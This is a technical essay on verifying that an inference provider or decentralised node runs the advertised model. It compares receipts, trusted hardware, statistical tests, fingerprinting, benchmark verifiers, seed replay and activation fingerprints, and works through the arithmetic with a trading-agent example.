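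Krishnan and colleagues require nine fields in every log entry: the type of evidence, the agent's identity, a fingerprint of the model, its readable name and version, the output's hash, a pointer to a companion log of content, a timestamp, a running hash of the log and a signature. The evidence is a zero-knowledge proof, a certificate from trusted hardware, or both. The full entries stay in an append-only log, and only the Merkle root is sent with the agent's access token. For financial decisions, they recommend checking the hardware certificate.

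The draft would need additions before a trading agent could rely on it. It has no separate fields for the system prompt, sampling rule or seed. Its glossary includes the "inference configuration" in the model's fingerprint, but its table of required fields mentions only weights and architecture. Under the table's definition, an operator could swap the system prompt without changing the fingerprint.

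It also doesn't require a client nonce. Krishnan and colleagues rely on hashes of the input and output plus the timestamp to prevent replays, but this doesn't rule out a replay when an agent sends the same prompt twice within a proof's permitted age. Including a nonce in the hashed input would fix this. Their sample entries for proofs and certificates include the input's hash, but their list of fields required in every entry does not.

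Their estimate that zero-knowledge proofs are practical only for models of up to about 100 million parameters is also out of date, since Anthropic's FlashProve prototype handles 400 billion. The draft expired on 19 September 2026 without becoming a standard.

Weight custody manifests are meant for developers who worry that customers will copy their closed weights or run them in ways they haven't approved. OPAQUE, a company that runs AI inside protected hardware, published the format in September 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). A manifest identifies the weights and lists a hash, called a measurement, of each approved version of the serving software. Both the model's builder and the custodian who controls the decryption key sign it.

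The weights reach the node encrypted. To decrypt them, the node requests a single-use challenge from the custodian's key service. Its hardware returns a signed certificate covering the challenge, the software's measurement and a temporary encryption key. If everything matches the manifest, the service encrypts the model's key so that only that running copy of the software can read it. The node must renew its permission regularly or stop serving and erase the key.

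In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique of OPAQUE demonstrates the decision with two requests. The service released a key to the approved software and refused one to a modified version. This tested only the program's logic, using made-up hardware evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 checks in the public test suite don't cover the GPU's cryptographic evidence either. According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers.

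Customers benefit mainly because a developer separate from the node operator vouches for the link between a named model and approved software. But the manifest controls who can unlock the weights, and doesn't record which model answered a particular request. A node could obtain the key properly, leave the approved model idle and answer the trading agent with a cheaper one, so the agent would still need a receipt from inside the protected area.

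### What a signature is worth

*AFiR* (Rotzin, 2026), a draft that extends the IETF proposal, would allow entries backed by a signature alone. Signing needs no special hardware, and Rotzin reports that it takes 0.785 milliseconds. The operator also signs a manifest of the model's fingerprint, quantisation and serving software. Rotzin's comparison of methods lists this manifest as an answer to model substitution, but Rotzin acknowledges that trust then depends on how the operator manages its keys.

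That is a serious limitation when the operator is the suspect, because an operator that swaps the model also holds the signing key and can sign the advertised model's fingerprint as easily as that of the model it ran. For this reason, Song does not consider signed receipts a sufficient check. Guan likewise accepts that a malicious signer's signature shows only that the signer made the statement.

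In CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), guidance from an industry coalition on AI security, deciding whether to trust a signer comes before checking the signature. If the signer turns out to have lied, customers can trust it less in future. That may be enough for thousands of 2-cent answers, but it won't recover the money if one of those answers causes a $200,000 loss.

Receipts are still worth collecting. They reveal changes made by a router that doesn't have the operator's key, and they stop the operator from later denying what it returned, which matters if somebody wants to claim the operator's deposit. They can occasionally prove cheating without a rerun. If the specification fixes the seed and guarantees identical bytes on every run, each request has only one correct answer, so an operator that signs both SELL and HOLD for the same request has signed at least one false receipt.

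## Testing a node with ordinary queries

The cheapest check is for an auditor to send the same batch of prompts to the node and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare the answers. This needs no receipt, special hardware or help from the operator. The trusted copy can run on the auditor's own machine if the weights are open; otherwise, it is normally the developer's own service. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, put the cost of one such test at 0.3 to 4.8 cents, depending on the model.

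A model can give different answers to the same prompt even without random sampling. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of two models, always taking the most likely token, and the outputs never matched exactly. If answers didn't vary, somebody could publish a set of test cases for everyone to run, as the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) pointed out. Because they do, the auditor has to compare how often different answers occur.

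### From prompts to a verdict

Miao and colleagues' test is a good model of the procedure:

1. Choose the prompts. They use five questions with a short list of possible answers, such as picking a letter, a number or a colour. Models have strong habits in such choices, and the habits differ from model to model.
2. Collect reference samples. The trusted copy answers each question 1,000 times. This costs 6 to 96 cents, and the auditor can reuse the results.
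3. Query the node with the same questions and settings, 50 times each.
4. Choose a test statistic, a single number that grows as the two sets of answers diverge.
5. Set the false-alarm rate, which is the share of tests an honest node may fail. They use 5%. The auditor has to fix it before seeing the results.
6. Flag the node if an honest one would produce so large a statistic less often than that.

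In a small example, the auditor freezes one hour's market data and sends the trading agent's own prompt 100 times to the trusted copy and 100 times to the node.

| | SELL | HOLD | BUY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted copy | 67 | 24 | 9 |
| Node | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Expected from each if the model is the same | 58.5 | 27 | 14.5 |

The last row is the average of the first two. Pearson's chi-squared statistic is the sum, over the six counts, of the squared distance from the expected count divided by the expected count. SELL contributes 2 × 8.5²/58.5, or 2.47, HOLD contributes 0.67 and BUY 4.17, for a total of 7.31. The p-value is the chance of a total at least this large if both sides run the same model. With three possible answers, it is exp(−7.31/2), or about 0.026.

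The auditor flags the node at a false-alarm rate of 5% but not at 1%. With the same proportions in a larger sample of 300 answers from each side, the statistic would be 21.9 and the p-value about 0.00002, so the auditor would flag the node at either rate.

A 5% rate is less strict than it may seem. An auditor who tests an honest node every day will flag it about 18 times a year, so a flag is a reason to repeat the test with more queries, and nowhere near enough to confiscate a deposit. Testing five questions separately at 5% each would raise the chance of a false alarm to 23%. Miao and colleagues instead combine the five p-values into one:

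```
T = average of tan(π(1/2 − p_j)) over all questions j
combined p = 1/2 − arctan(T)/π
```

When only one question has an unusually low p-value, the combined p-value is roughly that p-value times the number of questions. For example, if one question has a p-value of 0.026 and the other four have unremarkable ones, the combined p-value is about 0.13, so the node passes.

Miao and colleagues tried the test on 16 models, substituting each one for each of the others. Even for the hardest of the 240 pairs, the average combined p-value was about 0.005. For the four models whose results they break down by number of queries, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time with 250 queries. But changing the system prompt or sampling settings could make a node fail even though it ran the right model, and the test can't identify the cause of a failure.

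Longer answers require a different statistic because two free-form texts are almost never identical. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed the standard one, model equality testing, in 2024. It counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, then compares the average agreement within each source with the agreement between sources. The auditor gets a p-value by shuffling the source labels many times and counting how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the original.

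### Fingerprint prompts

Two-sample tests like these can show that two models differ. A fingerprint also suggests which model is answering. The auditor sends prompts chosen to bring out differences between models, then looks for the closest match to the answers in a database of known models. LLMmap, the best-known tool, distinguishes 42 model versions using eight queries, according to *AgentProv* (2026).

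Even one-word answers can identify a model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) collected answers to prompts such as "name a random number between 1 and 100", in four languages, from 165 models sold through OpenRouter. When the method was tuned to make false alarms and misses equally common, the rate of each was just under 11% with about a hundred queries and 7.3% with the full set of prompts. One endpoint sold as a company's proprietary flagship gave answers statistically indistinguishable from those of an open-weight Qwen model.

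Asking a model what it is works badly. Cai and colleagues found that models usually named their family and developer, but gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. Models often gave the wrong name when a single line in the system prompt identified them as Llama.

*AgentProv* raises an agent-specific problem, which is that many services return only a structured action, such as a tool call, leaving little prose to fingerprint. The trading agent gets only one word, but its auditor can still count SELLs, HOLDs and BUYs. For an agent that acts through tools, the auditor has to test the tool calls.

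### Benchmarks and model makers' tests

Some model makers publish such tests because their customers blame them for other companies' mistakes. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host of the company's Kimi models and checks whether the host calls a tool when the official service does. Its F1 score combines the share of the host's tool calls that the official service also made with the share of the official service's tool calls that the host also made. Because sampling is random, the official service scored only about 76% against itself on Kimi K2 Thinking, so Moonshot accepts any score above 73%.

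On 15 November 2025, two of 13 third-party deployments of K2 Thinking scored below that threshold. One was Chutes, which runs on the decentralised network Bittensor. It scored 68.1% and made 3,657 tool calls, compared with 1,958 from the official service, and 17% of Chutes's calls were malformed. Chutes passed with an older Kimi model. These tests of Chutes are the closest thing to a published audit of a decentralised network, since the larger studies of 2026 cover commercial hosts and resellers.

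Chutes's result doesn't show that it swapped the model, since genuine Kimi weights have done even worse. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post from the project behind vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, reports a test in which they produced 218 valid tool calls, against 1,286 from the official service. vLLM was leaving out the marker for the start of the model's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text. Corrections to the chat template and the way vLLM used it raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools the request hadn't offered, which the official service blocks with a filter. The template's effect on the results is a good reason to include its hash in the specification.

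Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* announced a later version of the test in April 2026. This version first checks that the host enforces the right sampling settings, since the wrong ones had caused many of the odd scores users reported. It then runs benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. They include AIME 2025, a mathematics competition whose long solutions reveal damage from quantisation that doesn't show in short answers. The procedure took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* offers similar scripts for the company's open models, with 16 attempts at each AIME problem. MiniMax publishes a test for its M2 models that covers tool calls and common deployment faults, according to EvalScope's *MiniMax-Vendor-Verifier*.

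Benchmarks reliably catch large substitutions. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 scored 62.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the 70-billion-weight version scored 78.2%. But the larger model still scored 77.8% when each weight was stored in 8 bits. An auditor who drew fresh questions for each model would need about 250,000 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting that 0.4-point gap.

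### What an audit of live services found

Cai and colleagues tested the methods on models they had altered themselves and did not estimate how many services cheat. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the audit Guan cites, examined 17 commercial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without disclosing where they get it. Zhang and colleagues call these services "shadow APIs". They found that 187 academic papers had used them, then tested eight models at each of three services between September and December 2025.

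LLMmap matched 11 of these 24 endpoints to a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model, but unusually poorly. Some of the mismatches were expensive:

| Service | Model advertised | Closest match | Price relative to the official one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights | 1.00 times |
| H | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights | 1.09 times |
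| A | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.10 to 7.25 times |

Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and loss of accuracy across the 24 endpoints, although a sample this small could miss a weak one.

False alarms alone can't explain 11 mismatches. When Zhang and colleagues tried LLMmap on six endpoints whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged endpoints running the advertised model 3% of the time. At that rate, testing 24 endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average. But LLMmap matched two of the 11 to larger, more expensive models than the ones advertised (GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini). These two may be misidentifications, since an operator trying to save money has no reason to substitute a more expensive model.

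Model equality testing had similar results, rejecting equality in 40 of 66 comparisons, but the outcome depended on the prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash at service E passed on mathematics and science questions but failed on two sets of harmful requests. On the endpoints with known models, the test missed 18.67% of substitutions, compared with 5% for LLMmap.

A matching fingerprint didn't guarantee normal performance either. All three services appeared to run the genuine Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.82% on the official service to about 37% on these three. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had reduced or switched off the model's reasoning to save money. Different models can also score similarly. Qwen2.5-7B came within two percentage points of GPT-4o-mini on a set of hard science questions, and fell clearly behind only on competition mathematics.

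They recommend avoiding an endpoint if it fails at any of four stages:

- Fingerprint: send at least 24 LLMmap queries. The endpoint fails if the closest match is another model, or if its distance from the claimed model's fingerprint is more than 1.25 times the official service's.
- Distribution: apply model equality testing with a false-alarm rate fixed in advance, such as 5%.
- Stability: run a benchmark in at least three separate sessions. The endpoint fails if the standard deviation of its accuracy exceeds 5% or that of its response time exceeds 15% of the average.
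- Operator: check that a registered legal entity stands behind the service.

They also advise repeating a few fingerprint queries daily or every few thousand requests, because services change their suppliers.

These thresholds are reasonable for choosing a provider but too unreliable for imposing penalties. The official GPT-5-mini service had an average distance of 14.57 with a standard deviation of 3.82, so a single run one standard deviation above average would exceed the 1.25 limit. If the errors are independent, the first two stages together would wrongly reject about 7.5% of honest endpoints. The response-time rule is especially unsuitable for a decentralised network, because an honest operator's home computer may slow down whenever its owner uses it.

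### Comparing nodes with one another on Gaia

Gaia is a decentralised network whose members run models on their own computers. Its nodes are grouped into domains, some with over 1,000 nodes, and the operators in each domain promise to run the same model and knowledge base. *Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Snewin and colleagues, 2025) proposed comparing these nodes with each other instead of with a trusted copy. Validators would ask all the nodes in a domain random questions throughout a 12-hour period and flag any node whose answers differed from the majority's.

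Yuan and colleagues compared answers by meaning, using an embedding model that turns each text into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B the same 20 factual questions, 25 times each. For each question, they averaged each model's lists and measured the distances between the averages. These were 0.16 between the two Gemma models and 0.31 between Llama and either Gemma. They report that the distances are 32 to 65 times the variation within any one model, and conclude that an observer can easily tell which node gave an answer.

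That ratio makes the models look easier to separate than they are. The distance combines the differences across all 1,536 numbers, but the figure for variation, at most 0.0062, is an average for a single number. Measured in the same way as the distance, the variation is √1,536 (about 39) times larger, which comes to 0.24 for Llama. A typical Llama answer is therefore about as far from Llama's own average as one model's average is from another's. Averages of 25 answers should still be distinguishable, but the experiment doesn't establish that one answer is enough to identify the model.

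It also included no quantised models, which are the most likely substitutes on home computers. Because the validators use the majority as the reference, they will flag the honest nodes if most of a domain's nodes switch to the same cheaper model.

### When a dishonest node passes

Small changes in precision are the hardest to detect. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit versions, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Model equality testing detected 8-bit versions of the smaller models less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from the 8-bit version. A node that makes such a change fails about as often as the false-alarm rate predicts, and its benchmark scores stay within their normal range, so its results look like those of an honest node.

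The number of answers needed to detect a substitution rises steeply as the share of substituted requests falls. Suppose the model behind the 50 SELLs, 30 HOLDs and 20 BUYs answers only a tenth of the requests. The node's expected counts then shift from 67, 24 and 9 to about 65, 25 and 10, and the test would need about 7,900 answers from each side, instead of 100, to produce the same statistic. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, model equality testing did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit model.

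Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with this by scoring each answer individually. Their auditor runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising each token of the node's answer is, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The score for a whole answer is

```
z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation
```

Honest hosts use different temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts, which tend to shift all the scores together. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the scores average zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. The limit is 5 to 8 such answers in 200, depending on the model and answer length, and comes from simulations of up to 19 legitimate configurations.

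On 26 honest endpoints, the test raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. When Mei and colleagues calibrated two older methods to tolerate the same range of configurations, those methods never detected 10% substitution with 200 requests. One was model equality testing and the other came from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). The new test did better, by an amount that depended on the case:

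| Claimed model and substitute | Answers | 5% substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by the previous release | Up to 30 tokens | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Same | Up to 400 tokens | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Gemma-4-31B, replaced by a cheaper sibling | Up to 30 tokens | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Same | Up to 400 tokens | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are the chance of catching the node with 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents and require two to eight minutes on a GPU. A node that substitutes the model for only some requests typically produces a mix of passes and failures, with more failures than an honest node would, so the auditor should record every result, including the passes. The test can still miss substitution. When the previous Qwen release came from its developer's own platform, the test caught it in at most 7% of audits of longer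 answers, whatever the share substituted.

The test is also poor at detecting reduced numerical precision. It flagged eight hosts that run 4-bit models in at most 1.3% of audits of short answers. With longer answers, it still never flagged the three Qwen hosts, and it flagged the five Gemma hosts in 2% to 53% of audits. It flagged a host that openly documents adding its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. A node that fails nearly every audit may therefore be running the right weights with an added system prompt.

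A node can also answer prompts it recognises as tests with the genuine model and everything else with a cheaper one. Public test sets make this easier, and half of Moonshot's 4,000 prompts are public. Such a node typically does well on published questions and worse on new ones, so the auditor should compare its results on both. A question repeated 50 times is also easy to recognise as a test. Mei and colleagues' method needs only one answer to each of 200 ordinary prompts, so an agent's owner could in principle score answers the agent has already received. The node would then have no separate test traffic to recognise, though one-word answers like the trading agent's give the method very little to score.

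None of these methods can verify a particular answer, so a node can pass every test and still alter the one decision that moves $200,000. An auditor may see nothing wrong with that answer, because a HOLD the operator got by sampling again looks the same as one it got honestly. Someone has to rerun that request with the agreed seed to tell them apart.

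## Recomputing an answer on another machine

An auditor can check an answer by loading the same weights, running the same prompt and seed, and seeing whether the same words come out. But two machines that both run the model correctly often calculate slightly different numbers, and occasionally this changes a word. So either every machine has to calculate in exactly the same way, or the auditor has to decide how much difference to accept.

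### Why honest machines disagree

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, as a few significant digits and an exponent, such as 1.23 × 10³. After every addition, the machine rounds the result to fit. Suppose it keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

```
(1000 + 4) + 4:   1004 rounds to 1000, then 1004 rounds to 1000 again
1000 + (4 + 4):   4 + 4 = 8, then 1008 rounds to 1010
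```

Both machines added correctly, but their totals differ by 10. The 16-bit format bf16, which many language models use, rounds about this coarsely, and a model adds up thousands of numbers to get each intermediate value. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that a list of eight numbers gave 102 different totals depending on the order of addition.

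The order in which a GPU adds numbers affects rounding. That order depends on the chip, the kernel (the small program that carries out one operation on a GPU), and how many requests the server is handling. Servers process requests in batches. In a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can compute whole sums by itself, but in a small one the software splits each sum among several cores to keep them busy, then adds up the partial results. Other customers' traffic can therefore change the rounding in the agent's request. Thinking Machines Lab identifies this as the main cause of varying answers, since repeating one multiplication on the same GPU gives the same bits every time. In models that send tokens to different experts, the choice of expert can also depend on the other requests in the batch.

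Most rounding differences have no visible effect because the most likely token is well ahead of the others, but they can change the answer when two tokens are nearly tied. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model with 235 billion weights about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can also change answers significantly. The problem is worst in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

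### Forcing identical results

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order however busy the server is. For example, a standard kernel might divide a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 at one moment and two pieces of 500 at another. A batch-invariant kernel always divides it into pieces of 256, with a final piece of 232. With such kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

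The fixed order is slower because it sometimes leaves part of the GPU idle. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version for SGLang, a program for serving models. Both posts measured the slowdown on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights:

| Software and attention kernel | Extra time compared with normal mode |
|---|---|
| vLLM, first version | 112% |
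| vLLM, improved attention kernel | 62% |
| SGLang with FlashInfer | 24% to 46% |
| SGLang with FlashAttention 3 | 27% to 36% |
| SGLang with Triton | 45% to 55% |

LMSYS reports an average slowdown of 34.35% with FlashInfer and FlashAttention 3. That figure dates from September 2025, when LMSYS was aiming for less than 20%, so newer software may be faster. SGLang's deterministic mode also accepted a seed for each request, which allows exact repetition even when the model samples at random. At that time, it didn't support mixture-of-experts models or models spread over more than two GPUs.

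If the operator passed on the full 34%, a 2-cent answer would cost about 0.7 cents more. That is a small price for an agent that may move $200,000. The auditor can then require an exact match, since any different token shows that the node departed from the specification or had a fault.

However, batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical results only on the same type of GPU with the same software, which is why the agent's specification named both. A network of home computers contains many types of GPU. It can either group nodes by hardware and have members of each group check each other, or accept small differences between results.

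### Why checking is faster than answering

A model generates one token at a time, and the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory for each token, so a 2,000-token answer requires about 2,000 reads. These reads take longer than the arithmetic.

Because a checker already has the finished answer, it can append the answer to the prompt and run the whole text through the model in one parallel pass, which gives the logits at every position. Servers use the same operation, called prefill, to read a prompt.

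Estimates of how much faster it is to check an answer than to generate it vary widely. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) put prefill's throughput at three to five times that of ordinary generation. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes training a reasoning model with the help of untrusted computers, reports checks up to 100 times faster than generation. A wide range is expected because a busy server already generates efficiently by reading the weights once for many requests. The highest figures probably apply to long answers from lightly loaded machines.

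This shortcut saves almost nothing for the trading agent, because its answer is a single word that the node produces with one pass over the prompt and one random draw. Checking the answer costs about as much as producing it, but that is still only cents.

A one-pass check can also be exact in principle. Thinking Machines Lab designed its attention kernel to add numbers in the same order whether the server processes a text all at once or token by token.

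### Replaying the tokens with the same seed

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", is designed for machines that don't match exactly. The main version, Token-DiFR, needs only the node's ordinary answer if the node used an agreed seed and a known sampling procedure.

It relies on a way of sampling that vLLM and most other modern serving programs use. Instead of drawing one number between 0 and 1, the software adds random noise, multiplied by the temperature, to every token's logit and picks the highest total. If the noise follows a particular distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, each token wins with exactly the probability it had before. The check then has five steps:

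1. The node returns its answer.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and answer through its own copy of the model in one pass and records the logits at each position.
3. It regenerates the noise from the seed, adds it to the logits and finds the winning token.
4. It subtracts the total for the node's token from the winner's total. The gap is zero if the tokens match. The verifier caps very large gaps so that a few odd tokens can't dominate.
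5. It averages the gaps over many tokens and flags the node if the average exceeds a limit set from honest runs.

The trading agent's logits for SELL, HOLD and BUY are 2, 1 and 0, and the temperature is 1. If the seed produces noise of 0.3, 1.1 and −0.4, the totals are 2.3, 2.1 and −0.4, so SELL wins. A node that reports HOLD has a gap of 0.2 from the winning total, and one that reports BUY has a gap of 2.7. A rounding error of 0.01 in the logits is too small to produce either answer.

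Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98% of tokens match exactly between honest machines. Two of their three models met that figure, matching about 99% of tokens on every honest setup. For the third, a mixture-of-experts model called Qwen3-30B-A3B, the rate fell to 97% when the node used an A100 GPU and the verifier an H200, and to 95% with different serving software. These percentages are also less impressive than they look, because much of language is predictable and 76% to 85% of tokens matched even with the wrong seed.

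The detection results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest case, show how many tokens the verifier needs. The scores cover only false-alarm rates below 1%. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| What the node changed | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.792 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
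| Context stored in 8 bits | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The test missed the small temperature change because the verifier had to tolerate the differences between several honest setups. When node and verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

A node running a 4-bit model can lower the temperature until its answers are, on average, exactly as surprising as the genuine model's. This made a test based on average surprise little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the substitution because it replays the seed.

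Karvonen and colleagues also tried the method on five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always took the most likely token and needed no seed. Groq's results were close to those of the 16-bit model, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertises. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. At least two of them used an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest host could pass such a test by using the genuine model only when the temperature is zero.

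### Setting a limit

The match rates are enough for a worked example. On Qwen3-8B, about 1% of an honest node's tokens differed from the verifier's, compared with 8% for a 4-bit version of the model. Suppose the auditor checks 300 tokens and flags the node if 12 or more differ. If mismatches are independent, the binomial formula gives:

| | Honest node | 4-bit substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Expected mismatches | 3 | 24 |
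| Chance of 12 or more | 0.006% | 99.8% |

This limit doesn't carry over to other models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an honest node with an A100 differs on about 3% of tokens and the 4-bit version on 7%, so the same limit would wrongly flag about 19% of honest nodes. The auditor would need about 650 tokens and a limit of around 31 mismatches to reduce both errors, flagging an honest node and missing the 4-bit version, to about 1%.

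Mismatches aren't fully independent, since one unusual prompt can produce several, so it is better to check tokens from many different answers. The limit on mismatches is better set from trial runs on every type of machine the network allows. As a shortcut, Karvonen and colleagues suggest making a small deliberate change to one trusted setup, such as storing its context in 8 bits, and tolerating differences up to the size that change produces.

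The trading agent produces one token per hourly request, so collecting 300 tokens would take 12.5 days. A 4-bit model's token would match the genuine model's more than nine times out of ten, so a single match is weak evidence of which model ran.

To detect an altered answer, the auditor has to judge that one token by itself. In the honest runs of Qwen3-8B, only one or two tokens in 1,000 had a gap above 0.2, so 0.2 is a plausible tolerance. With the trading agent's logits, an honest run returns HOLD in 24% of requests. In another 4%, a different word scores highest but HOLD is within 0.2 of it, so an operator who wants HOLD can switch the answer to it without failing the check. For an agent that runs hourly, that is about one opportunity a day.

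A stricter false-alarm rate makes this worse. To flag only one honest token in 100,000, the tolerance would have to be about 4.3, which would let HOLD pass in 96% of requests. Some of the large gaps on honest tokens probably come from filters that remove unlikely tokens before sampling, because a tiny rounding difference can decide whether a token is removed. An agent without these filters may be able to use a lower tolerance.

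Lin and Zhang's condition allowed about one false alarm in a billion for a 2-cent job that could yield $200,000. No tolerance in these experiments comes near that rate. For large decisions, the agent should use deterministic kernels on matching hardware. Setting the temperature to zero also helps, because SELL then leads HOLD by 1.0 every time, and the operator can't wait for a random draw that brings them close together.

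### Fingerprints of the model's internal calculations

A token contains little information about the calculation that produced it. The activations, the model's intermediate values, contain much more, but there are too many to send. For Llama 3.1 8B, the final layer alone produces 4,096 values per token, or 8 kilobytes.

*TOPLOC*, a method from the decentralised AI company Prime Intellect, uses only a small selection of the activations. Once every 32 tokens, the node finds the 128 largest values in the final layer's activations, because rounding affects large values least. It then constructs a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, each a position and its value, and sends the coefficients. This takes 258 bytes, so a 2,000-token answer needs about 16 kilobytes. The verifier runs the text through the model in one pass, finds its own 128 largest values, puts their positions into the polynomial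 and compares the results with its own values.

A node passes if at most 38 of the 128 values have a different exponent and the remaining digits differ only slightly. The limit lies in a wide gap between honest and altered runs:

| What differed between node and verifier | Values with a different exponent |
|---|---|
| Type or number of GPUs | At most 20 |
| Attention kernel | At most 28 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
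| Hidden instruction to avoid mentioning poverty | At least 74 |
| Hidden advertisement for a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| Model | At least 125 |

*TOPLOC* reports no false alarms and no missed substitutions in these tests, which used 512-token answers. That is encouraging but doesn't establish a false-alarm rate of zero, because the limits come from the same measurements and the honest runs were bound to pass. Even on fresh data, 1,200 honest answers without a false alarm would be consistent with a rate of up to about 0.25%.

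The precision tests were also easier than most cases an auditor would face. The method caught nodes that used 16-bit numbers when the verifier expected 32-bit ones. With 8-bit numbers in place of 16-bit ones, the margin was small, and the paper expects reliable detection only when both machines have the same setup. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to using a single limit for all models. When they trained a separate detector for each model, the detectors identified 4-bit weights from *TOPLOC*'s fingerprints after a few tokens.

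They also propose a fingerprint called Activation-DiFR. The node and the verifier use a shared random seed to combine thousands of activations into a few numbers, then measure the distance between their results. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens and 8-bit context from 16, again at false-alarm rates below 1%. It needed 25% to 75% less data than *TOPLOC* for the same accuracy. This kind of fingerprint suits the trading agent better than replaying tokens, because a few one-word answers could be enough to detect a 4-bit model.

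But neither kind of fingerprint checks how the node chose its tokens. It shows that the advertised model processed the text, and a node can run that model on text it wrote some other way. The laundering that Song describes therefore passes. Redrawing until the answer is HOLD also passes, since the activations are the same whichever word the operator picks. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using fingerprints and seed replay together for critical applications.

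*TOPLOC* also warns that a customer could search for prompts that cause unusually large rounding errors and make an honest node fail. A competitor has a reason to look for such prompts if a node that fails loses its deposit.

*INTELLECT-2* used the method in practice. Untrusted nodes generated text for training and sent *TOPLOC* fingerprints with it. Verifiers checked a selection of batches that the nodes couldn't predict, rewarding valid ones and penalising invalid ones.

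### Comparing complete hidden states

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for models too large for one home computer. The system divides the model's layers into segments. Each node runs one segment and sends its results, called hidden states, to a coordinator, which forwards them to the next node. For every token, each node also signs the Merkle root of its hidden states.

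This is far more data than *TOPLOC* needs. The experiments use Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 values per token at each boundary between segments, or 14 kilobytes at 4 bytes per value. However, the system has to send these hidden states anyway to run a divided model.

Each verifier takes the recorded input to one segment, runs that segment over the whole text in one pass, and compares its output with the node's. A node passes if fewer than 5% of the values have a different exponent, the average difference is below 0.01, and two other measures of small differences are within their limits. In one comparison between an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090, 1,240 of 3,584 values were identical. When the Nvidia card ran a quantised version of the model, 29 were identical.

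With these limits, the check detected 99.85% of attacks and wrongly rejected 1.9% of honest runs. The attacks included quantised models and verifiers that skipped their work. A separate test on an 8-bit version of the model detected more than 99.9%. Wang and colleagues don't report how detection varies with answer length, and their timing test used 128 tokens.

A false-alarm rate of 1.9% is too high for automatic penalties. Lin and Zhang's condition allowed only about half that rate, even when cheating gains no more than the fee. Allowing an average difference of 0.05 would reduce false alarms to 1.1% and still catch 99.45% of attacks. Having other verifiers check the answer too could lower the rate further, as long as they don't all make the same mistake.

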